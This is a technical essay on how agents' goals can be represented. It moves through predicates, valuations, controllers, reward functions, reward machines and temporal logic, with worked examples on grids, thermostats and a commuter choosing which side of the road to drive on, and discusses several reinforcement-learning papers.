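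Other psychologists object to the feedback loop itself. *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* compares each part of a thermostat with its supposed human counterpart. A thermostat needs only a signal that the temperature is off, but a person has to notice a discrepancy, judge whether it matters and want to reduce it. According to *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), people also create discrepancies by taking on new challenges. For example, a runner who has just met her target time may set herself a faster one.

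One reply is that the loops form a hierarchy. The runner may have a higher goal of becoming a better athlete, and adopting the faster target reduces the discrepancy at that level. This is plausible for one change of target, but it explains the new reference value by a higher one and leaves the origin of the highest values unexplained.

### Selection and control

A controller can reach a set point without listing its options. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. A *selection* process generates candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them, as an algorithm does when it tries many settings for a neural network. It can try terrible candidates along the way, because only the one it outputs counts. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one trajectory. Its sensors give it partial feedback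 during the flight, but it can't fly the route again, and every turn affects which turns it can make next.

*Control vs Selection*, a later post, compares two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile finds it by control, steering towards more heat. Someone who could teleport to any point and back could find the same target by selection, visiting places until they came to the right one.

The difference affects how we measure success. Yudkowsky's measure in bits requires a set of possible outcomes, and a selection process's candidates provide one. A missile takes only one path, so we have to decide what else could have happened. A controller may also lack an explicit target. Demski notes that a thermostat could use so many sensors and corrections that no single part represents the temperature it maintains, and that plants achieve complicated things with no apparent target inside them.

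Many systems use both selection and control. A chess program controls the course of a real game, in which it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among thousands of simulated continuations. If its model of the opponent is wrong, it can select well among these continuations and still control the game badly. Selection can also produce controllers, as when evolution produces plants.

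Demski considers several ways to distinguish selection from control precisely and finds exceptions to each. Perfect feedback doesn't turn control into selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still only controls the temperature. Having options that past choices don't change isn't enough either. A gambler playing slot machines with fixed odds can try any machine at any time, but has to live with the result of every pull. The most promising test is whether only the final result matters or every step along the way does. Evolution is a counterexample, because Demski regards it as selection even though it acts on living populations throughout the process. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about the question.

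### Goals as models of the world

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) extends the set point from a single number to a model of the world. In Ngo's proposal, a *goal-model* has the same form as an agent's world-model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be rather than how the agent thinks it is. We can therefore speak of the distance between a belief and a goal, and of moving towards the goal.

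Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function has to score every possible state, so in practice it usually depends on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume or how well off they are. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a much richer model of that one goal, including how the parts fit together, which separate scores for each part would miss. But that model may not help them score a supermarket, or even a rather bad cathedral.

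Ngo compares such an agent to a rocket fixed on a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss to the left or right. Ngo suggests that intelligent agents might steer like this through much more complicated spaces, at least once they are close to their goals. A chief executive can keep a company on a steady upward path, but a schoolchild who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer toward it and has to select a plan first.

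One reply in the discussion disputes the last example, because the student will live through only one career and so is still an example of control. On this view, a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best is closer to doing selection.

Ngo also asks where the criteria for selecting plans come from, and proposes another control process, in which people think of themselves as good, successful or loved and choose goals and plans that maintain this identity. This identity would then be something that the highest loops in Carver and Scheier's hierarchy regulate. When a reader asked why people prefer one identity to another, the answer in the thread was that they prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the process starts from whatever their brains rewarded in the past.

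### Two failures and two gambles

Suppose the builder has only enough money left to finish either the tower or the roof. Being able to steer towards the ideal doesn't determine which unfinished cathedral is better. The thermostat has the same limitation. Its corrections suggest that 18 degrees is better than 17, since it moves the room from 17 to 18 on the way to 20, and that 22 is better than 23. But they don't determine whether 18 is better than 23. The thermostat doesn't need that comparison, because it would stop at 20 before getting from one to the other.

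Ngo thinks that asking for such scores is probably the wrong question, because great artists don't compromise on their vision. But an agent may have to compromise just to choose its next step. Suppose a room should be at 20 degrees with 50 per cent humidity, and is now at 16 degrees with 50 per cent. Each degree of heating lowers the humidity by 3 points, and there is no humidifier. The controller can't reach the ideal, so it has to decide when to stop heating. Let T be the temperature and H the humidity. If the controller minimises

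9(20 − T)² + (50 − H)²

it stops at 18 degrees. If it gives both errors equal weight, it stops at 16.4. The two controllers share one picture of the desired room and differ only in how they measure the distance to it, which amounts to a valuation. A rule such as "get the temperature right first" needs no weights, but it ranks states too. The agent could do without any ranking if it had a humidifier and could correct each error separately.

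Another reply to the post accepts part of this. It compares a goal-model to a program and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. It suggests that an agent can sometimes derive a ranking from its goal-model, though perhaps only for the part of the world where it has to act. The goal-model may also remain useful after changes that make the utility function useless. For example, the sailor who was looking for the edge of the world can choose another destination if his goal was to go where nobody has been.

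An agent needs more than a distance from the set point to choose between gambles. Suppose one heater always leaves the room 2 degrees too cold, and another has an even chance of leaving it exactly right or 3 degrees too cold. The second heater is better by average error (1.5 versus 2), but the first is better by average squared error (4 versus 4.5). Both measures rank temperatures in the same order and give the same direction of correction at every temperature. To choose between the heaters, the agent needs something like a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

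The builder faces this choice too if a daring vault would be magnificent but might collapse. She can refuse to assign numbers to the options, but she still has to choose which vault to build. Ngo's student is supposed to compare plans by how likely they are to succeed, which is enough only if every success is equally good.

### Goals as predictions

*On Goal-Models* draws on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's related theory, *active inference*, treats action as a way to make predictions come true. Suppose an agent predicts that a room will be 20 degrees but feels 16. It can remove the mismatch by changing its prediction to 16, which is learning, or by heating the room, which is action. The prediction works as a goal only if the agent keeps it despite contrary evidence.

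If such a prediction assigns a probability to every outcome, it contains a valuation. Let the agent predict temperatures on a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The logarithm of the probability density is then

log p(T) = constant − ½(20 − T)²

so the squared error reappears as a measure of how improbable the temperature is. If the agent also predicts humidity on a separate bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the two errors get the weights 9 and 1 from the last example. A complete prediction of this kind is therefore as global as any utility function. Ngo is in any case dissatisfied with defining models only by the predictions they produce, which he compares to defining a parliament as something that outputs laws. He is more interested in how many partial models, which sometimes disagree, reach a single prediction.

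An agent that acts on predictions need not maximise expected utility. In active inference, agents typically favour policies whose predicted outcomes match a preferred distribution, and the full theory also favours actions that reduce uncertainty. Suppose the preferred distribution gives 20 degrees a probability of 0.9 and 18 degrees a probability of 0.1. One heater always produces 20 degrees, and another produces 20 on nine days out of ten and 18 on the tenth. An agent that maximises the average log probability of outcomes under this distribution chooses the first heater. An agent that only tries to match the distribution chooses the second, which matches it exactly. This agent prefers the mixture to both a constant 20 and a constant 18, but an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a mixture to everything in it. The preference is strange if the 0.1 only meant that 18 degrees would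 be tolerable.

A comment on Ngo's post describes a simpler agent that works by prediction, the *decision transformer*. The model learns from recordings of behaviour, such as people or programs playing Atari games. To make it play, we specify that the player eventually wins and have it predict the player's next action. It plays reasonably well without a utility function or reward function, and it may not even be able to estimate the probability of winning.

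But the model doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win. Suppose players in the recordings chose action A 90 per cent of the time and won half of those games, and chose B 10 per cent of the time and won 80 per cent of those. Out of 100 games, they won 45 with A and 8 with B. If we tell the model that the player won, it will predict A about 85 per cent of the time, although B is the better move. The comment suggests that people make a similar mistake when they ask what someone would normally do in their situation instead of what would work best.

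## What each form of goal can express

Abel and Ho propose that a goal's meaning is a preference over policies. We can use this to compare notations. A notation *expresses* a goal in an environment if we can write something in it that ranks the policies as we intended.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of intended ranking. The simplest divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The second ranks policies from better to worse, and the third does the same for histories of a fixed length. Both may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function expresses a division if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, all the acceptable policies must also have the same expected return.

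### Driving on the same side

Suppose a commuter lives on an island with no law about which side of the road to drive on. She drives to work every morning and home every evening, keeping left or right on each drive. Either side is fine as long as she uses the same one both ways. This environment has two states, morning and evening, which alternate whatever she does. If she always makes the same choice in a given state, she has four possible policies. LL and RR are acceptable, but LR (left in the morning, right in the evening) and RL are not.

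A Markov reward can depend on the time of day and on the side she takes now, but not on the side she took earlier. Let m(L) and m(R) be the rewards for the two sides in the morning, and e(L) and e(R) the rewards in the evening. If she starts in the morning, the return of LR is

G(LR) = m(L) + γe(R) + γ²m(L) + γ³e(R) + … = (m(L) + γe(R)) / (1 − γ²)

and the other three returns have the same form. If we add the returns of LL and RR, each of the four rewards appears once. The same is true of LR and RL, so

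G(LL) + G(RR) = G(LR) + G(RL)

If LL and RR were both better than LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the commuter's rule, whatever the discount factor.

For example, suppose she gets 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right, with a discount factor of 0.9. LL then has a return of 10, LR about 5.26, RL about 4.74 and RR 0, so RR comes last even though it is acceptable. This reward does express the rule "keep left at least once a day", because RR is the only policy that breaks that rule. But no Markov reward expresses the rule in the stricter sense, because if LL, LR and RL had equal returns, the equation would give RR the same return.

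The same argument applies to Abel and colleagues' own example, where the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. They prove that for each of the three kinds of ranking, some environment has a ranking of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho later restate the result more strongly, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because a reward can make either action best or both equally good.

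*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact condition for the stricter version, in which the acceptable policies are exactly the best ones. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and a policy must be acceptable exactly when it always chooses from these lists. The commuter's rule fails because both lists would have to include left and right, which would also permit LR and RL. No Markov reward can also make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

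Abel and colleagues also measured how often such failures occur. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment doesn't measure how often goals people care about would fail, since people don't choose goals at random.

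Designers can check whether rewards can express a particular task. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy is likely to collect it, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds rewards satisfying all the inequalities or shows that none exist. But the designer needs to know the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

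### The axiom about time

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to be possible. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility u.

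A utility function u over histories already gives us a reward of sorts. If we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and make the reward for each step the resulting change in u, the rewards add up to the utility of the history so far. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, so it may not be Markov.

Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history in which t comes first and A follows. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two continuations A and B,

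u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Adding the same step to the front of two histories must therefore multiply the difference between their utilities by a number that depends only on that step. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries.

Suppose t is a bus ride, A is a good dinner and B is a poor one, and a coin toss decides each of two lotteries. In the first, heads gives a bus ride and then the good dinner, and tails gives the poor dinner straight away. In the second, heads gives a bus ride and then the poor dinner, and tails gives the good dinner straight away. Both lotteries offer an even chance of a bus ride and an even chance of a good dinner, and differ only in which dinner comes after the ride. If γ(t) is 1, the diner must be indifferent between them. If γ(t) is 0.9, the dinner matters a little less after a bus ride, so she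 prefers the second lottery. She would be indifferent if the outcome with the bus ride had a 10 in 19 chance in each lottery.

A Markov reward follows in one step. If B is the empty history, the equation becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A)

We can therefore use u(t) as the reward for step t, and applying the equation step by step gives the discounted return. Conversely, the preference defined by any such reward and discount satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues thus proved that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents it.

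The commuter's preferences violate the fifth axiom. Keeping left in the evening is better than keeping right if she kept left in the morning, and worse if she kept right. The difference in value between keeping left and keeping right in the evening is therefore positive in one case and negative in the other, but the axiom requires both differences to be the same number multiplied by something that isn't negative.

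*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a simpler version of the axiom, which requires that the past never changes which of two continuations is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to their own if γ(t) may also be greater than 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a stronger requirement for some goal-seeking agents, under which utility is the difference between a function's values at two states. Such a utility meets the loop condition for directional goals.

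The theorem doesn't guarantee the single, fixed discount factor that most reinforcement learning programs use. It also doesn't show whether our goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality, such as choices in experiments, by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave when pursuing them. But someone who thinks the Allais preferences are reasonable will not accept that every goal has to satisfy the independence axiom.

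Giving up independence does make more goals expressible. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies goals with several rewards, where a policy is acceptable if its return from each reward reaches a minimum. Two rewards are enough for the commuter. The first pays 1 for keeping right in the morning and 1 for keeping left in the evening, and the second pays 1 for the opposite choices. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a minimum of 4 for each, only LL and RR pass:

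| Policy | First return | Second return | Both at least 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 4.74 | 5.26 | yes |
| RR | 5.26 | 4.74 | yes |
| LR | 0 | 10 | no |
| RL | 10 | 0 | no |

But suppose she tosses a coin at the start to choose between LR and RL for good. Her expected return from each reward is 5, so the coin toss passes even though neither of its outcomes is acceptable. If she tosses a coin between LL and RL instead, her expected return from the second reward is only 2.63, so she fails. Replacing LR with the better policy LL has made the lottery worse, which violates independence.

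### Adding memory to the state

Another solution is to keep a single reward and add memory. The commuter could leave a note on the dashboard each morning recording which side she took, and get a reward of 1 that evening if she keeps to the same side. LL and RR then each have a return of 4.74, and LR and RL each have a return of 0. The reward is Markov if we count the note as part of the state. However, a commuter who reads the note could keep left all day on Monday and right all day on Tuesday without losing any reward. If she has to choose one side for good, the note must record the side she took on the first morning.

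A *reward machine* is a general way to add such memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte et al., 2020) describes it as having a finite number of memory states. Certain events move it from one to another, and the reward for a step can depend on the current memory state.

We can use one for the goal "visit cell 1 before cell 7" on the line of cells. The memory is 0 until the agent enters cell 1, and 1 from then on. Entering cell 7 ends the episode and pays 1 if the memory is 1, but nothing if it is 0. This turns a predicate on histories into a Markov reward on pairs of a cell and a memory state. The values under the best policy are:

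| Memory | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Best step from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cell 1 not yet visited) | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.430 | left |
| 1 (cell 1 visited) | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | right |

Cell 3 now has two values and two best actions. According to *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023), the best policy for a discounted reward of this kind needs only one fixed action for each pair. On the original line of cells, this is a policy with finite memory.

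Rewards for partial success work in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a version of the Office World, a standard test environment, in which the agent gets rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks in a fixed order. The machine only has to track how many sub-tasks the agent has completed, so its memory stays small as the list of tasks grows. But if the agent can visit ten places in any order, the machine has to track which ones the agent has visited, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, memory states.

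A finite memory also limits what the machine can track. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, the patterns that a device with finite memory can recognise. They can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting. For instance, no reward machine can check whether an agent has visited two places equally often over a history of any length, because the difference between the counts could exceed any fixed memory. Ordinary reward machines also output only fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary at random.

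### Which notations cover which

Some goals on histories cannot be expressed as a reward, even with memory. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen formalisms for specifying an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Subramani and colleagues determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

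Reward machines can express every goal that Markov rewards can, since a reward machine with a single memory state is a Markov reward. They can also express the commuter's rule, which a Markov reward can't. But neither can express every goal that linear temporal logic, the notation for achievement and maintenance goals, can. When policies involve chance, Subramani and colleagues rank them by the probability that the formula is true.

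Suppose a robot has the maintenance goal of never dropping the vase it carries. A policy with even a one in a million chance of dropping the vase at every step will almost certainly drop it eventually. The formula "always intact" therefore gives this policy a score of 0, the same as smashing the vase at once. Only a policy that never drops the vase scores 1. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 for every step with the vase intact, and the discount factor is 0.9, the perfect policy has a return of 10 and the slightly risky one has a return of about 9.9999.

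A different discounted reward wouldn't solve this, even with a reward machine, because a small enough change in the policy changes the return only slightly. To match the formula, the return would have to be the same for every policy that has some chance of dropping the vase, however small, and jump to a higher value when the chance is zero. The difficulty comes from discounting rather than a lack of memory, since the machine could easily record whether the vase is broken. For most purposes, the reward's ranking is more sensible than the formula's, because it distinguishes a careful robot from one that smashes the vase immediately.

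Temporal logic can't express some goals that Markov rewards can. When the policy and the environment are both deterministic, each policy produces a single history, and a formula is either true or false of that history. The formula can therefore divide policies into two groups, but it can't rank a gold medal above silver and silver above bronze. A Markov reward can do this by assigning 3 to gold, 2 to silver and 1 to bronze.

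Subramani and colleagues also consider the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This can express some goals that Markov rewards and reward machines can't, but it ignores anything that affects reward for only a finite time. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step after settling in cell 7. Its average is 1 whether it arrives after four steps or four million. Discounted rewards distinguish these cases, and so can a formula that sets a deadline.

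Even a utility function that can assign any number to any history cannot express some goals, such as a satisficer's goal of having at least a 0.99 chance of success, because a higher chance would always mean a higher expected utility. Subramani and colleagues show that we can express such a goal by calculating the expected return and then applying the threshold to it.

The comparison covers only policies that depend solely on the current state, though they may choose actions at random. This leaves out, for example, the best policy for visiting both cell 1 and cell 7. Subramani and colleagues expect many of their results, but not all, to hold for policies with memory.

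### Expressive power and ease of computation

A notation that expresses more goals may be harder to use. In Abel and Ho's table of eleven goal languages, the main computational criterion is whether the language supports *dynamic programming*, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Seven of the eleven entries are:

| Goal language | Supports dynamic programming? | Expressive power |
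|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | yes | Markov |
| First-order logic, as in classical planning | yes | Markov |
| Temporal logic | yes | beyond Markov; includes time |
| Average reward | yes | beyond Markov |
| Lexicographic (goals in strict order of priority) | no | beyond Markov |
| Satisficing | unknown | beyond Markov |
| Reward programs | varied | beyond Markov; includes time and composition |

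In this table, "beyond Markov" can't always mean that a language expresses everything a Markov reward does. Subramani and colleagues show that neither average reward nor temporal logic in its usual form can express every Markov reward. Temporal logic in that form is therefore not strictly better than Markov reward, although the table lists it as more expressive and just as easy to compute with. Abel and Ho's source for the temporal-logic entry is the work on reward machines, which can express every Markov reward. The first-order logic entry also overstates what a planning goal can express, because such a goal is either met or not and can't rank the three medals.

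The column on dynamic programming doesn't show differences in how much computation is needed. Abel and Ho note that average rewards are harder to compute than discounted ones. For goals that depend on history, dynamic programming works on the enlarged state, so the ten places would multiply the number of states by 1,024. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive notations in their comparison are intractable in general, but they didn't study the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability.

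### Games that people make up

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) wanted to see which of these notations people's own goals require. They asked participants to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a game that one player could play there and score. They translated each of the 98 games they collected into a short program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score.

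The researchers based their programming language on PDDL, so the programs contain predicates such as "the ball is in the bin". The programs also use terms like "once", "then" and "until" to specify how conditions follow one another in time. In one game, for example, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk, so some conditions must hold throughout and others must become true in order. A separate part of each program specifies how to turn successes into points. These games combine predicates on histories with a valuation.

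The games shared many parts. When the researchers ignored which objects were involved, the five most common structures accounted for 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, though half of the 126 structures appeared only once. Participants avoided physically awkward goals. They had players throw balls and stack blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then trained a model to recombine and vary such programs, and had 100 other people rate its games alongside the originals. Some of the model's games had the same general features as a human game, such as the type of throwing or stacking involved. On average, raters scored these about as highly as human games on all seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Games with combinations of features that no participant had used seemed less human-like and were harder to understand than human games.

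These results suggest that programs of this kind capture much of the structure of the games, but not that people store their goals as programs. The researchers translated the games by hand and accept that some meaning was probably lost. They also asked for games with scores, so the study can't show that people naturally attach scores to their goals.

One of their everyday examples is Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of a particular supermarket car park. He had to remember which spaces he had already used. For a car park with 200 spaces, a reward machine would need a memory state for every possible set of used spaces, or about 10⁶⁰ (2²⁰⁰) states. A program needs only a list of the 200 spaces, with a tick beside each one he has used. The program makes the goal much easier to write down and check, but an agent that computed a value for every possible state of the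 list would still need to compute about 10⁶⁰ values.

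## How the form of the goal affects the choice of actions

On the line of eleven cells, the predicate required a search, the values required a comparison of neighbouring cells, and the direction required no lookahead. But that line had no obstacles. Adding one makes the three forms differ in where they lead the agent, as well as in how much work they require.

### A wall in front of the target

Suppose a grid has three rows, A to C, and six columns. The agent starts in B2, wants to reach B6, and can step up, down, left or right. A wall fills A5 and B5, so the only way past is along the bottom row. The table gives the smallest number of steps from each cell to the target.

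| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | wall | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 (start) | 5 | 4 | wall | 0 (target) |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An agent with only the predicate "I am in B6" doesn't have these numbers, so it has to search a map of the grid. The simplest search looks at the cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. It explores 14 of the 16 free cells before it gets to B6.

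A better method is A\* search, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It gives each cell n that it has found a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the steps that remain. The search always continues from the cell with the lowest score, and it stops when that cell satisfies the predicate. On the grid, h can be the number of steps to B6 if there were no wall.

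The start has a score of 0 + 4 = 4. B3 (1 + 3) and B4 (2 + 2) also score 4, so the search first goes straight to the wall. All the other cells it has found by then score 6. If it breaks ties in favour of the cell nearest the target, and then of the upper one, it tries A4 next, which leads to no new cells, and continues through C4, C5 and C6 to B6. It has then explored seven cells, half as many as the simple search. Trying A4 took some computation but no steps, because the agent hadn't moved yet.

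If h never overestimates the remaining steps, A\* always finds a shortest route. Suppose it were about to stop with a route of eight steps when one of six existed. Some cell on the shorter route would still be waiting to be explored, with the correct value of g and an estimate that is not too high. Its score would be at most 6, so the search would have chosen that cell first.

The estimate h is a rough valuation, so A\* uses two forms of the goal. It uses the predicate to decide when to stop and the valuation to decide where to look next. If h is 0 everywhere, A\* uses only the predicate and becomes the simple search.

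An agent with a full value function can skip the search. With the reward and discount from the line of cells, an agent in B4 finds a value of 0.656 in the cells above and to the left, and 0.81 in the cell below, so it steps down. Someone has to compute the values first, for example by marking the target 0, its neighbours 1, their neighbours 2, until every free cell has a number. This takes more work than one A\* search, but the agent can use the result from every starting cell.

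An agent that follows the bearing to B6 steps right to B3 and B4 and then pushes against the wall. Requiring each move to bring it closer doesn't help, because B4 is two cells from the target in a straight line and all its free neighbours are further away. The agent could get past the wall if it had a stored arrow for each cell, with B4's pointing down. It could then act without comparing moves, but someone would have to work out the arrows from a search or a table of values.

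### Robots caught between forces

Many mobile robots have used a more sophisticated kind of bearing, calculated from a *potential field* in which the target pulls the robot and obstacles push it away. The sum of these imaginary forces gives the direction of travel. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) describe a version they had built. The robot divides its surroundings into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres and records a level of confidence that each one contains an obstacle. The push from a cell is proportional to this confidence and to 1/d², where d is the distance to the cell. The pull of the target has the same strength everywhere.

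Suppose the goal pulls the robot with a force of 1, and a wall straight ahead pushes it back with a force of 1/d² at a distance of d metres. At 2 metres the push is only 0.25, so the robot keeps going. At 1 metre the two forces cancel, and the robot has no direction to move in. In a U-shaped pocket, the side walls also push the robot back towards the middle, so a small nudge won't free it. Engineers call this a *local minimum*, because the robot moves downhill on a valuation and every nearby point is higher. Runestone Academy's *Limitations of Reactive Navigation* explains that a robot that steers only by its current sensor readings has no map and no memory of where it has been.

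The table of steps also defines a landscape, but one without such traps. Every free cell that is n steps from the target has a neighbour that is n − 1 steps away, so an agent can always get one step closer until it arrives. The straight-line distance and the sum of forces lack this property because they don't include the length of the route around obstacles. Engineers have designed potential fields without false minima, but they compute these fields from a map of the whole space.

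Koren and Borenstein first tried special rules for getting out of traps, but gave them up because the resulting routes were often too long. Instead, they let the robot follow the forces until it detected that it was trapped, then called a planner to find a new path from the available information. This combines the two methods sensibly, since the robot searches for a path only when following the forces fails.

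Koren and Borenstein also found that the pushes from two door posts can add up to a force pointing away from the doorway, so the robot may turn away from a gap it could fit through. In a narrow corridor, a small protrusion in one wall made their 125-kilogram robot swing from side to side until it crashed. Sensor noise can't explain this, because they had switched off the sensors and entered the obstacles by hand. According to their analysis, such swinging is more likely when the robot is fast or heavy or reacts with a delay. The swinging is therefore partly a control problem, like the room whose temperature alternated between 18 and 20 degrees. Koren and Borenstein eventually abandoned potential fields.

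### Moving the wall

Suppose someone now slides the wall down one cell, so that it fills B5 and C5. This closes the bottom route and opens one along the top. The correct table is the old one with its top and bottom rows swapped.

The predicate "I am in B6" needs no correction. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael define the set of goal cells separately from the operator that determines which cells the agent can move to from each cell, and the wall affects only the operator. After correcting its map, the agent searches again and finds a route along the top, also six steps long. If it doesn't know about the wall, it sets out on the old route and discovers the change in C4, after three steps. From there it needs five more, so the trip takes eight steps instead of six.

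The agent with the old table also goes to C4. Even if it sees that C5 is now blocked, it can't get any further. The free neighbours of C4 are B4 and C3, and both have the old number 4. Whichever it moves to, the lowest number nearby is the 3 in C4, so it goes back. It will go back and forth forever unless it corrects the numbers. The number for B4 is still right, because the target is still four steps away, but the agent chooses by the numbers of the neighbouring cells, and those are wrong. An agent with stored arrows also gets stuck, because the arrow in C4 points into the wall.

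The table combines what the agent wants with the layout of the grid, so a change to either can make it wrong. Changing the wall doesn't make the bearing to B6 out of date, because the bearing doesn't depend on the wall. In both layouts, the agent follows it to B4 and stays there. If the target moved instead, the bearing would adjust by itself, but the predicate and the table would need the same corrections as on the line of cells.

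An outdated table can still help a search. If someone only adds walls, no route gets shorter, so the old numbers never overestimate and A\* can use them as h and still be guaranteed to find a shortest route. If someone opens a gap, the old numbers may be too high. For example, the old number for A4 is 5, but the target is now three steps away.

### Two goals with the same value

A correct value may not be enough to choose an action, as with the earlier agent that knew only the number for its own cell. This matters for systems that serve many goals. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input, so one policy can serve many goals, and its value function V(s, g) depends on both the state and the goal. Such systems often have a planner that proposes a nearby subgoal and a controller that tries to reach it. The planner gives the controller a short list of numbers, z = φ(s, g), which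 encodes the subgoal g relative to the state s.

In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) examine a common way of learning this encoding. The HIQL method learns φ as part of its value function, so that the value can be computed from z, and then gives the same z to the controller. Hyeon and colleagues argue that an encoding learned this way can leave out exactly the information the controller needs.

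They use an endless line as an example. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and its goal is either cell 2 or cell 4. Each step before it arrives has a reward of −1, so the value under the best policy is

V\*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ)

which is −1 for both goals. The best actions are opposite. If z is the distance |s − g|, the controller receives "cell 3, distance 1" in both cases and can't act correctly in both. If z is the difference s − g, it receives 1 for cell 2 and −1 for cell 4, and can compute both the value and the best step.

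To make this exact, let S be the state, G the goal, Z the encoding, V the value under the best policy and A the best action. The *conditional mutual information* I(A; G | S, Z) measures how much the goal would reduce our uncertainty about A if we already knew S and Z. An encoding is *value-sufficient* if

Δ_V = I(V; G | S, Z) = 0

and *action-sufficient* if

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

For the distance encoding, Δ_V is 0, because the distance determines the value. If the two goals are equally likely, either of two actions is equally likely to be best until we learn the goal, so Δ_A is 1 bit.

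More training can't remove this gap. Hyeon and colleagues measure how far the controller's action probabilities are, on average, from those of the best policy. They prove that this error is the sum of a modelling error, which training can reduce, and Δ_A, which depends only on the encoding.

For an encoding that is value-sufficient, they also prove that

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is how much information the goal adds about the best action for someone who knows only the state and the value. The second is how much of that information the encoding provides. On the line, the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0 if the encoding is the distance, which makes Δ_A 1 bit, and 1 bit if the encoding is the difference, which makes Δ_A 0. Value sufficiency guarantees that Z determines V but doesn't require Z to distinguish between goals with the same value, so it doesn't imply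 action sufficiency.

The sign of g − s is enough to choose the best step on the line, but it doesn't determine the value.

### Four encodings on a small grid

Hyeon and colleagues then built a world small enough to compute these quantities exactly. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid can move in four directions, pick up a red or a blue cube, and put it down. Each goal specifies one cube and its destination, so there are 32 goals. They found the number of steps to each goal by working backwards from success, as we did for the table, and calculated both gaps over 120,960 state–goal pairs.

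| Encoding | What it keeps | Δ_V | Δ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | displacements from agent to cube and from cube to destination | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | only the signs of these displacements | about 0.99 | about 0.0003 |
| Value only | only the value | 0 | about 0.23 |
| Distances | distance from agent to cube and from cube to destination | 0 | about 0.08 |

All the encodings except "value only" also include what the gripper is holding, and the first two include which cube the goal concerns.

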